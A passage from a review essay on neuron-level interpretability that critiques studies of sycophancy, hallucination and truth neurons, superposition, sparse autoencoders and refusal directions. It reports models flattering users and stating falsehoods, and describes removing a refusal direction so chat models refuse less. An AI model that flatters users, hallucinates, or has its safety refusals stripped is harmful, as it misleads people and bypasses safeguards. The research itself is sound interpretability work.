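O'Brien and colleagues name four benchmarks in their abstract. NLP, PHIL and POLI ask about language research, philosophy and politics, and give the percentage of questions on which the model prefers the sycophantic answer. Syco-Bench consists of four separate tests. Higher scores mean more sycophancy throughout:

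| Test | 2B, untrained | 2B, trained | 9B, untrained | 9B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLP (%) | 91.26 | 50.00 | 98.59 | 83.36 |
| PHIL (%) | 90.35 | 50.15 | 98.71 | 60.81 |
| POLI (%) | 50.22 | 79.60 | 74.20 | 86.13 |
| Syco-Bench: siding with the user | −0.28 | 0.23 | 1.21 | 0.42 |
| Syco-Bench: mirroring the user's position | 4.39 | 2.68 | 4.25 | 1.80 |
| Syco-Bench: favouring the user's ideas | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
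| Syco-Bench: accepting delusions | 2.90 | 3.30 | 3.00 | 3.43 |

Both models' scores on POLI show more sycophancy, although the paper describes the result as an improvement. Both models also became more likely to accept delusional statements. Four of the smaller model's seven scores got worse.

Even the large improvements are hard to interpret. A model that ignored the user's opinion might prefer the sycophantic answer about half the time, but so would a model that no longer understood the question and was guessing. The smaller model's scores of 50.00% and 50.15% are consistent with both explanations. A test of general ability could distinguish between them. O'Brien and colleagues don't report one, although they warn that training so few neurons can easily make a model forget other things.

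They also report no test with a random 3% of units, so the improvements could come from the training examples regardless of which units were trained. In the closest comparison, they chose the units with a probe on the raw activations instead of the autoencoder's features. The two probes gave their largest weights to quite different units, yet the results were similar. In the smaller model, the raw-activation version scored 50.32% on NLP and 53.98% on PHIL. In the larger one, it did better on NLP and worse on PHIL. The exact choice of units may therefore not matter much.

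Another problem is that the "bad neurons" appear to be residual coordinates, like "neuron 1512", and not hidden units of the MLP. When O'Brien and colleagues translate the probe's weights back, they get a vector with the same shape as the MLP's input, which has one entry per residual coordinate. For each selected entry, they train one column of each matrix leading into the hidden layer and one row of the matrix leading out. In the usual layout of these matrices, those weights connect one residual coordinate to every neuron in the layer.

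Other recent work on sycophancy has mostly studied units larger than single neurons. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) compares probes on the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention heads, then steers with the directions the probes find. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) found directions that reproduce up to 98% of the behavioural shift when added to a neutral run, but removing the same directions from sycophantic runs changed the behaviour by less than 7%. If the rest of the model can compensate this well for losing a whole direction, removing a single neuron is unlikely to have much effect.

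*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) links sycophancy to lying through shared attention heads. In Qwen2.5-72B, ablating an entire MLP layer changed the sycophancy signal from these heads for 14 of the 16 layers tested. Some MLP layers promoted agreement and others opposed it. The experiment doesn't show which neurons within the layers were responsible.

### H-Neurons

The evidence on hallucination, in which a model states something false as if it were true, does concern MLP neurons. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, asked six chat models trivia questions, ten times each. They kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without admitting ignorance. For the words containing the answer itself, they measured each neuron's share of its layer's output:

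`contribution = length of (activation × output vector) / length of the layer's whole output`

Using lengths makes strongly negative activations count as much as strongly positive ones. A classifier then learned to predict wrong answers from the contributions of all the neurons at once. Its training included an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values and drives most weights to exactly zero. The neurons left with positive weights are the "H-Neurons".

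They make up between 0.01 and 0.35 of every thousand neurons. That is about 35 neurons in Gemma-3-4B, which has 348,160. Gao and colleagues trained the classifier only on TriviaQA and tested it on new questions of four kinds. NQ-Open contains general questions that people typed into a search engine, BioASQ is biomedical, and NonExist asks about things the researchers invented. The table gives the accuracy in percent, with the accuracy of a classifier using equally many random neurons in brackets:

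| Model | H-Neurons per 1,000 | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | NonExist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.35 | 78.4 (61.7) | 71.5 (56.1) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.01 | 81.0 (61.1) | 71.3 (56.8) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.10 | 76.9 (62.0) | 70.7 (59.7) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.18 | 83.6 (65.2) | 68.6 (58.5) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
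| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.02 | 70.1 (56.1) | 63.3 (53.0) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.01 | 82.7 (68.4) | 67.2 (58.9) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

The transfer to biomedical questions is good evidence that the neurons respond to more than trivia vocabulary. Transfer failed once, on invented subjects in Llama-3.1-8B, where the classifier did worse than chance.

The neurons may respond to unfamiliar subjects rather than to errors. Questions that a model always gets wrong are usually about more obscure subjects than those it always gets right. A neuron that responded to unfamiliar names would therefore separate the two sets of questions, and it would also respond to invented names. Comparing right and wrong answers about equally obscure subjects would help to distinguish the two explanations.

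Gao and colleagues instead think the neurons represent "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they seem to want. To test this, they multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 and measured four kinds of compliance: accepting a question's false premise, such as that cats have feathers; relying on misleading text in the prompt; changing a correct answer when the user objects; and following harmful instructions.

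Compliance generally rose with the scaling factor. The average slope was about 3.03 in the three smaller models and 2.40 in the three larger ones. If the slopes are in percentage points per unit of the factor, going from silencing the neurons to tripling their activation raised compliance by about nine points in the smaller models and seven in the larger. The rise was not always steady; in Gemma-3-4B, sycophancy increased and then fell.

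The over-compliance theory would explain why one set of neurons affects four behaviours, but there might be a simpler explanation. The test with misleading text counts a model as compliant when it correctly reports what the text says, so an intervention that made the model worse at reading would also make it seem less compliant. Gao and colleagues conclude that simply turning the neurons up or down is not enough to control hallucination.

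They also applied the classifiers, without retraining, to the corresponding base models. All six still detected wrong answers much better than chance, so the neurons carried this information before alignment training. Their weights also changed less than average during that training. On a ranking of all neurons from 0 (most changed) to 1 (least changed), where the average is 0.5, the H-Neurons averaged 0.97 in Mistral-Small but only a little above 0.58 in some other models. We would also expect both findings from neurons that respond to unfamiliar subjects, because a model must already distinguish familiar subjects from obscure ones to predict ordinary text.

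### A second search finds different neurons

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a related medical model. Their classifiers kept only two to nine neurons in each case. In Gemma, the AUROC was 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on BioASQ and 0.628 on NQ-Open.

They say detection on the first two exceeds the original results, but they compare an improvement in AUROC with an improvement in accuracy, which are different measures. They also count an explicit refusal to answer as incorrect, so a question on which the model always admits ignorance goes into the "hallucinated" group. A neuron that responds to "I don't know" would look like a hallucination neuron as a result. Gao and colleagues excluded such answers.

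Zeroing the neurons had a small effect. In Gemma, zeroing nine of them lowered accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%. Zeroing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so the selected neurons made a difference of one point. In MedGemma, zeroing seven neurons lowered accuracy on BioASQ from 48.6% to 47.7%, and doubling their activations lowered it further, to 46.7%. If these neurons caused hallucinations, we would expect zeroing them to raise accuracy, but accuracy fell in both models. Cavus and colleagues did not check whether other abilities suffered.

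Their most useful contribution is a set of checks on whether repeating the search finds the same neurons. An L1 penalty selects neurons unreliably when they are correlated. If two neurons carry the same information, the classifier needs only one, and a slight difference in the data can determine which it keeps. In Gemma, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value with at least one discarded neuron.

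Repeating the search on resampled versions of the same data found only some of the same neurons. The average overlap, which is the number of neurons two searches share divided by the number that at least one of them found, was between 0.45 and 0.69. If two searches each find ten neurons and share six, their overlap is 6/14, or 0.43. With an L2 penalty, which spreads weight over correlated neurons instead of picking one, at most a quarter of the originally selected neurons were among the top-ranked.

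The overlap between datasets was small but larger than chance would explain. The TriviaQA search found ten neurons and the BioASQ search found eight, and four were the same. Two random selections of those sizes from 348,160 neurons would almost never share even one. BioASQ and NQ-Open had none in common, so no neuron appeared in all three lists. Yet a classifier trained on any one dataset worked better than chance on the others. Information about wrong answers seems to be spread over many correlated neurons, and each search finds only a few of them.

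### Truth neurons

In *Truth Neurons*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that help six chat models choose true statements. They used 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a collection designed around common misconceptions. Each question had one true and one false answer, labelled A and B in random order.

Li and colleagues scored units with integrated gradients, a refinement of activation × gradient. It averages the gradient at several points, here 20, between a baseline and the actual activation, rather than using the gradient at a single value. This makes it less misleading when the model is nearly certain. A unit's score was its contribution to the letter of the true answer minus its contribution to the letter of the false one. They selected units on half of the questions and tested the units' significance on the other half, with a Bonferroni correction. The search covered attention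 as well as MLP layers, so some of the "truth neurons" are not neurons in the narrow sense of MLP units.

They found between 35 and 655 units per model and set them to zero. As a control, they zeroed equally many random units. The last two columns give accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test with four options per question:

| Model | Truth neurons | TruthfulQA, intact (%) | Random units zeroed (%) | Truth neurons zeroed (%) | MMLU, intact (%) | MMLU, truth neurons zeroed (%) |
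|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35 | 65.67 | 65.91 | 58.59 | 62.10 | 62.70 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 114 | 55.55 | 55.47 | 49.90 | 51.87 | 44.54 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 655 | 50.76 | 51.42 | 49.38 | 50.81 | 28.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 | 62.15 | 62.10 | 43.31 | 61.29 | 53.85 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 181 | 58.06 | 58.46 | 50.04 | 45.21 | 44.73 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 75 | 61.89 | 61.85 | 49.35 | 58.68 | 55.73 |

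The units clearly matter more than random ones, and removing only 37 of them lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by nearly 19 points. But four of the six models ended up within a point of 50%, the score expected from guessing between two answers. A model would score about 50% if it could no longer tell true answers from false ones, or if it could no longer match its answer to the right letter.

The selection method makes this second explanation more likely. Li and colleagues kept only the questions that a model answered correctly, which is sensible for studying what it knows, but it means that the true answer was always the one the model had chosen. A unit that only helped to turn the chosen answer into "A" or "B" would therefore raise the true letter and lower the false one every time, and would get a high score even if it had nothing to do with truth.

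OLMo-2-7B fits this description. It already scored close to chance on TruthfulQA, yet zeroing its truth neurons cut its MMLU score from 50.81% to 28.13%, near the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Qwen's MMLU score did not fall. Accuracy on TriviaQA, which was also converted to a choice between two answers, fell in all six models, by 0.6 to 11.3 points. Asking the models to write out their answers instead of choosing letters would be a better test of truthfulness.

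Li and colleagues did not test base models. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) reports that models represent a simple notion of truth as a direction in their activations after pretraining, and that steering along this direction nudges them towards true statements. A direction can combine thousands of neurons, so no single neuron has to correlate closely with truth.

### Which results rest on a single neuron?

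Nearly all of these findings concern groups of neurons, from a couple of H-Neurons to more than half of a model. None of the sycophancy or truthfulness studies described here tests a neuron by itself. Neuron 4,146 in layer 16 of Gemma 3 4B is a candidate for a single neuron that tracks hallucination. The search selected it for both TriviaQA and BioASQ, and again in MedGemma. Cavus and colleagues propose ablating it alone but have not done so, and its correlated neighbours might well compensate for its loss.

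The only single-neuron intervention used neuron 770 in GPT-2 Medium. Subtracting its output vector achieved about 60% of DPO's reduction in toxicity, but the researchers subtracted the vector at every token, whether or not the neuron was active, and chose the amount themselves. Yang and colleagues later set all 128 toxic neurons to zero in the same model, on the same prompts, and toxicity fell only from 0.453 to 0.409, less than a third of the drop from subtracting neuron 770's vector alone. The neuron's normal activity therefore can't explain most of that larger drop, unless other neurons in the group were cancelling its effect. Subtracting its output vector works well for steering the model away from toxic words, but GPT-2 produces most of its toxic text without relying on this neuron.

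## Is a single neuron the right unit of explanation?

Since about 2023, many interpretability researchers have doubted that single neurons are a good unit of explanation. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give three reasons for the doubt: a neuron often responds to several unrelated things, representations seem to change from layer to layer, and recalling a fact seems to involve many neurons. They and several other teams argued in late 2026 that the field had given up on neurons too soon.

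### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

The standard example of a polysemantic neuron comes from an image-recognition network. According to AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons*, it activates for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and nobody has found anything these have in common. If a refusal neuron were also polysemantic, a high activation might mean a harmful request or something irrelevant.

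Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, suspected that neurons with a clear meaning would reappear when the same model was trained again. They ran 100 million tokens through five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed. For every neuron in one model, they found the most correlated neuron in each of the others, then subtracted the correlation they would get if the other model's neurons were randomly rotated. Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) in GPT-2 Medium scored above 0.5, compared with about 4% in GPT-2 Small.

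These "universal" neurons were usually easy to interpret. Some respond to a particular letter of the alphabet, one is active just after a comma, and one makes the model less likely to write a year. Gurnee and colleagues took the rarity of universal neurons as evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most behaviours. That evidence is indirect, since a neuron with no counterpart in other models can still have a clear meaning in its own model.

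The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a network needs to represent more concepts than it has neurons, and does so by giving the concepts overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in very small networks, which compress a list of concepts `x` into a shorter vector `h` and then try to recover the list:

`h = W x`

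`y = ReLU(Wᵀ h + b)`

Suppose there are three concepts, A, B and C, but `h` has only two numbers. The network can space the concepts evenly around a circle, 120 degrees apart:

`A = (1, 0)    B = (−0.5, 0.87)    C = (−0.5, −0.87)`

When only A is present, `h` is (1, 0). With `b` at zero, multiplying by `Wᵀ` gives 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C. ReLU turns the negative numbers into zero, so the output correctly contains only A. When A and B are both present, `h` is (0.5, 0.87) and the output is 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C, which is the right pair of concepts at half strength. When all three are present, their vectors cancel out and every output is zero. Superposition therefore works well only if few concepts occur at the same time.

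Neither number in `h` represents a single concept. The first is positive for A and negative for B and C, while the second is zero for A and has opposite signs for B and C. No nonlinearity acts on `h`, so these numbers are more like residual coordinates than neurons, but *Toy Models of Superposition* also found limited cases in which a network can compute with concepts stored this way. In a real model with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, compared with −0.5 in the toy example, so each pair of concepts would interfere very little.

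However, a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, as the post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. For example, a network might use two neurons to store two concepts, one as the activations (0.7, 0.7) and the other as (0.7, −0.7). These directions are perpendicular, so the concepts don't overlap, but each neuron responds to both.

### Refusal as a direction

If concepts correspond to directions that combine many units, behaviours might too. Refusal is the best-known example. Researchers find a refusal direction by subtracting the average residual stream for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that removing this one direction from the residual stream made chat models refuse far less often, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests.

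This result is compatible with a role for neurons, because neurons help to write the direction in the first place. If `r` is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, then:

`amount of r in the stream = a_1 (w_1 · r) + a_2 (w_2 · r) + ... + the rest`

Each term is one neuron's activation times the component of its output vector along `r`. "The rest" comes from the attention layers and the token's initial vector. If the total is 10 and one neuron supplies 8, refusal may well depend on that neuron. If 2,000 neurons supply 0.005 each, removing any one of them changes the total by 0.05%. Yang and colleagues did a similar calculation for toxicity in GPT-2 and found tens of thousands of small changes.

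The sum also suggests caution in interpreting experiments that change a behaviour by forcing one neuron's activation, because the neuron's output vector is itself a direction. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons' output vectors steer models about as well as methods that need training. So a neuron can be effective for controlling refusal because its output vector happens to point in a direction that affects refusal, even if the neuron supplies little of the refusal signal in normal use.

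### What a sparse autoencoder does

If a model stores concepts in superposition, researchers need a way to recover them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to do this. It takes an activation vector `x` from the model, turns it into a much longer list of feature activations `f`, and then rebuilds `x` from that list:

`f = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)`

`rebuilt x = W_dec f + b_pre`

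Training rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding `x` accurately while keeping nearly all of `f` at zero. Each feature has its own direction, a column of `W_dec`, which researchers hope will match one concept. In the example with three concepts, an ideal autoencoder would learn A, B and C as its features and turn (−0.5, 0.87) into (0, 1, 0). Real models have far more features. A typical set for Llama 3.1 8B has eight for every residual coordinate, or 32,768 per layer.

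*Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) argued that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding". In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata recalls that the median neuron in Anthropic's small, one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. He also recalls that a 2023 OpenAI project, which he started, found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

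Sparse autoencoders have their own problems. Arora and colleagues note that the rebuilt vector never quite matches the original, which leaves an error that nobody can interpret. Training can also split one concept into several features, or produce a specific feature that replaces a more general one in some of the cases the general one should cover. Each model also needs a newly trained autoencoder, whereas its neurons are already there.

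### Neurons compared with learned features

Arora and colleagues suspected that earlier comparisons had put neurons at a disadvantage. Researchers had often compared autoencoder features with an MLP's outputs rather than its hidden activations. In the team's subject–verb experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, the hidden activations gave much smaller sets of important units than the outputs did. For each of four sentence types, the team used 300 sentence pairs to choose the most important units, then tested those units on 40 other pairs.

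Describing subject–verb agreement still took somewhat more neurons than autoencoder features when units were scored with integrated gradients, the usual method. With RelP, which treats each nonlinear step as a fixed multiplier when computing the gradient, neurons described the behaviour as compactly as features did. Subject–verb agreement is a simple grammatical task, so the result doesn't establish that the same holds for refusal or flattery.

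*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) suggests that learned features often duplicate single neurons. The study examined 13 publicly available transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. It called a feature a "neuron feature" if both its input and output directions closely matched those of a single neuron. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, neuron features accounted for 58% of all feature activations in the smallest model studied and 83% in the largest.

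Neuron features were also more reproducible. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the same transcoder twice with different seeds, and in nearly every configuration, most of the features that appeared both times were neuron features. Even in a transcoder with a million features, only about 22,000 reappeared, which is close to the number of neurons in the layer it imitated (20,480, counting each neuron once for each sign).

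Transcoders did better than single neurons at representing specific things, such as a particular pair of words. For 1,500 common word pairs, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the feature and the neuron that best detected each pair, then checked the text that activated each most strongly. The feature's strongest example contained the right pair 75.6% of the time, and the neuron's almost never did. Gemma 3 4B also had no single neuron for "red" in the layer they examined. It used three polysemantic neurons, and the transcoder's features for "red" combined between two and four neurons each. A search for a single neuron would miss a narrow behaviour, such as refusing one type of request, if the model represents it in the same way.

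### How many neurons have one job?

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, makes the boldest claim. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. These figures count each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, so a neuron with a different function for each sign would count as two single-function units, although it would look polysemantic to someone who considered only the size of its activation.

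He argues that a neuron that seems to respond to a random mixture of things usually started with one idea and expanded to related ones. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He also thinks researchers misread the early image-recognition evidence for superposition. When he retrained the image-recognition network with later improvements to the architecture, but the same size and data, the share of neurons in its last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to between 99% and 100%.

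Cammarata's 90% estimate depends heavily on what counts as one job, as he acknowledges. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He counts these as related, but a stricter judge might not. This difference in strictness could explain part of the gap between his estimate and the roughly five meanings per neuron that Liu and colleagues counted in Llama-3.1-8B.

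Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, tested a more measurable claim, that only a neuron's strong activations matter much. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. On every token, they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts the router chose to zero, and the model's prediction loss rose by 2.9%. If the loss were 2.0, it would rise to 2.058, and perplexity would rise from about 7.4 to 7.8.

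The damage is small on average, but an average over ordinary text is a poor measure of rare behaviour. Refusals make up a tiny share of such text, so a model could lose much of its ability to refuse without a noticeable rise in loss.

Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a short description of each. Given only the description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token, accurately enough to undo 73% of the restorable damage from ablating the neuron. But random text is an easy comparison, so a description such as "requests for something illegal" would pass the first test even if the neuron also responded to crime novels.

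In the post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), LessWrong user testingthewaters asks whether these results would hold on unusual text, including gibberish, system prompts and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). This matters especially for alignment because the people most likely to trigger harmful behaviour write unusual prompts on purpose.

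Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron adds to the output instead of what activates it. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, neuron 2,760 of layer 28 is active for two largely unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it makes the word "John" more likely. Across the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

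They interpreted the neurons' output vectors with the J-lens, which estimates how a vector in the middle of the model will affect later words by averaging that effect over many positions in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions add a lot of noise to the average and make the readings less reliable, so the 1% may depend partly on the tool.

Their result also doesn't mean that a neuron's activation is easy to interpret. The John neuron has one clear effect on the output, but it activates in discussions of both the Bible and password cracking, so it is a poor detector of either subject. A refusal neuron could similarly make "Sorry" more likely both in refusals and in ordinary apologies.

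### Strong activations are clearer than weak ones

Some of these findings conflict less once we separate strong activations from moderate ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how easily a language model could recognise the texts that activate a given unit. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features on the texts that activated them most strongly, but noticeably worse on texts from the whole range of activations.

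*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2026) found that even the neurons most closely associated with a concept also respond to other concepts, but that different concepts tend to produce activations of different sizes, with little overlap. For example, a neuron's activation might be about 6 on harmful requests and about 2 on news reports about crime. An activation of 6 would indicate a harmful request, but a rule that treated anything above 1 as harmful would also flag the news reports.

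Avrahamy and colleagues take a position between the two camps. They think most neurons are polysemantic but that researchers can separate a neuron's meanings using its weights alone. They use a method called ROTATE to find directions close to a neuron's weight vector that strongly affect only a few words, and treat each direction as a separate "channel". They had a language model describe each channel and write new texts to match. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the matching texts activated the neuron more than unrelated texts did for 71% of the channels. The same was true for at most 49% of descriptions based on sparse autoencoder features.

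### Larger models use more neurons per token

The most direct reply to Goodfire is a pseudonymous LessWrong post, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026). It repeats the ablation test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, and counts how many neurons each model has to keep on each token when allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed rose about twentyfold:

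| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's 92.2% leaves something out. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and Goodfire left it untouched. Once the shared expert is included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, not 7.8%. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers the share it needs to 12%.

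Another objection is that routing can make a neuron in a mixture-of-experts model look more selective than it is, because the neuron only receives tokens that the router sends to its expert. A neuron that responds to the word "bank" would seem to be about finance if its expert received only financial text. inneratom-ai tested this on two such models by sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective within those groups, so much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens beforehand. The test did not include Goodfire's model, whose router depends much less on which token it receives, so the effect there could be smaller.

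The inneratom-ai study measured how many neurons a model uses, not what they mean, so these results don't show that neurons lack clear meanings. A model could need 286,000 neurons to predict a token even if each had a single, obvious function. inneratom-ai plans a separate study to test the 90% estimate. The count also covers everything the model needs to predict a token, including grammar and topic, so any one behaviour could involve far fewer neurons.

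### A readable neuron can be dispensable

This dispute involves two questions that can have different answers: whether a neuron has a meaning that people can read, and whether a behaviour depends on that neuron. Suppose six neurons each respond only to harmful requests, each adds 1 point to the score for refusing, and the model refuses whenever the total is at least 3. All six are easy to interpret, and any of them would make a good detector. But removing one leaves 5 points, so the model still refuses. Changing its answer would require removing four.

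Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. The fact is therefore spread across many neurons but still readable from them. A behaviour can also depend on a few neurons without being readable from them, as when a model refuses a request using the few critical neurons it needs for all coherent output.

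Arora and colleagues tested both single neurons and groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, they found 257 neurons that contributed substantially to the output, picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, and sorted these into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Changing the activations of a whole group altered the model's top answer for five of the six groups. When they suppressed the Texas group, for instance, the model named the capital of a different state.

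A single neuron can be readable and also control one step of a model's reasoning. Neuron 8,079 in layer 23, for example, belongs to the group for naming a capital, and its description refers to the word "is" in sentences about state capitals. Arora and colleagues multiplied its activation by factors between 0 and 2, and on most of the 50 questions they could make the model answer with the state, such as "Texas", instead of its capital.
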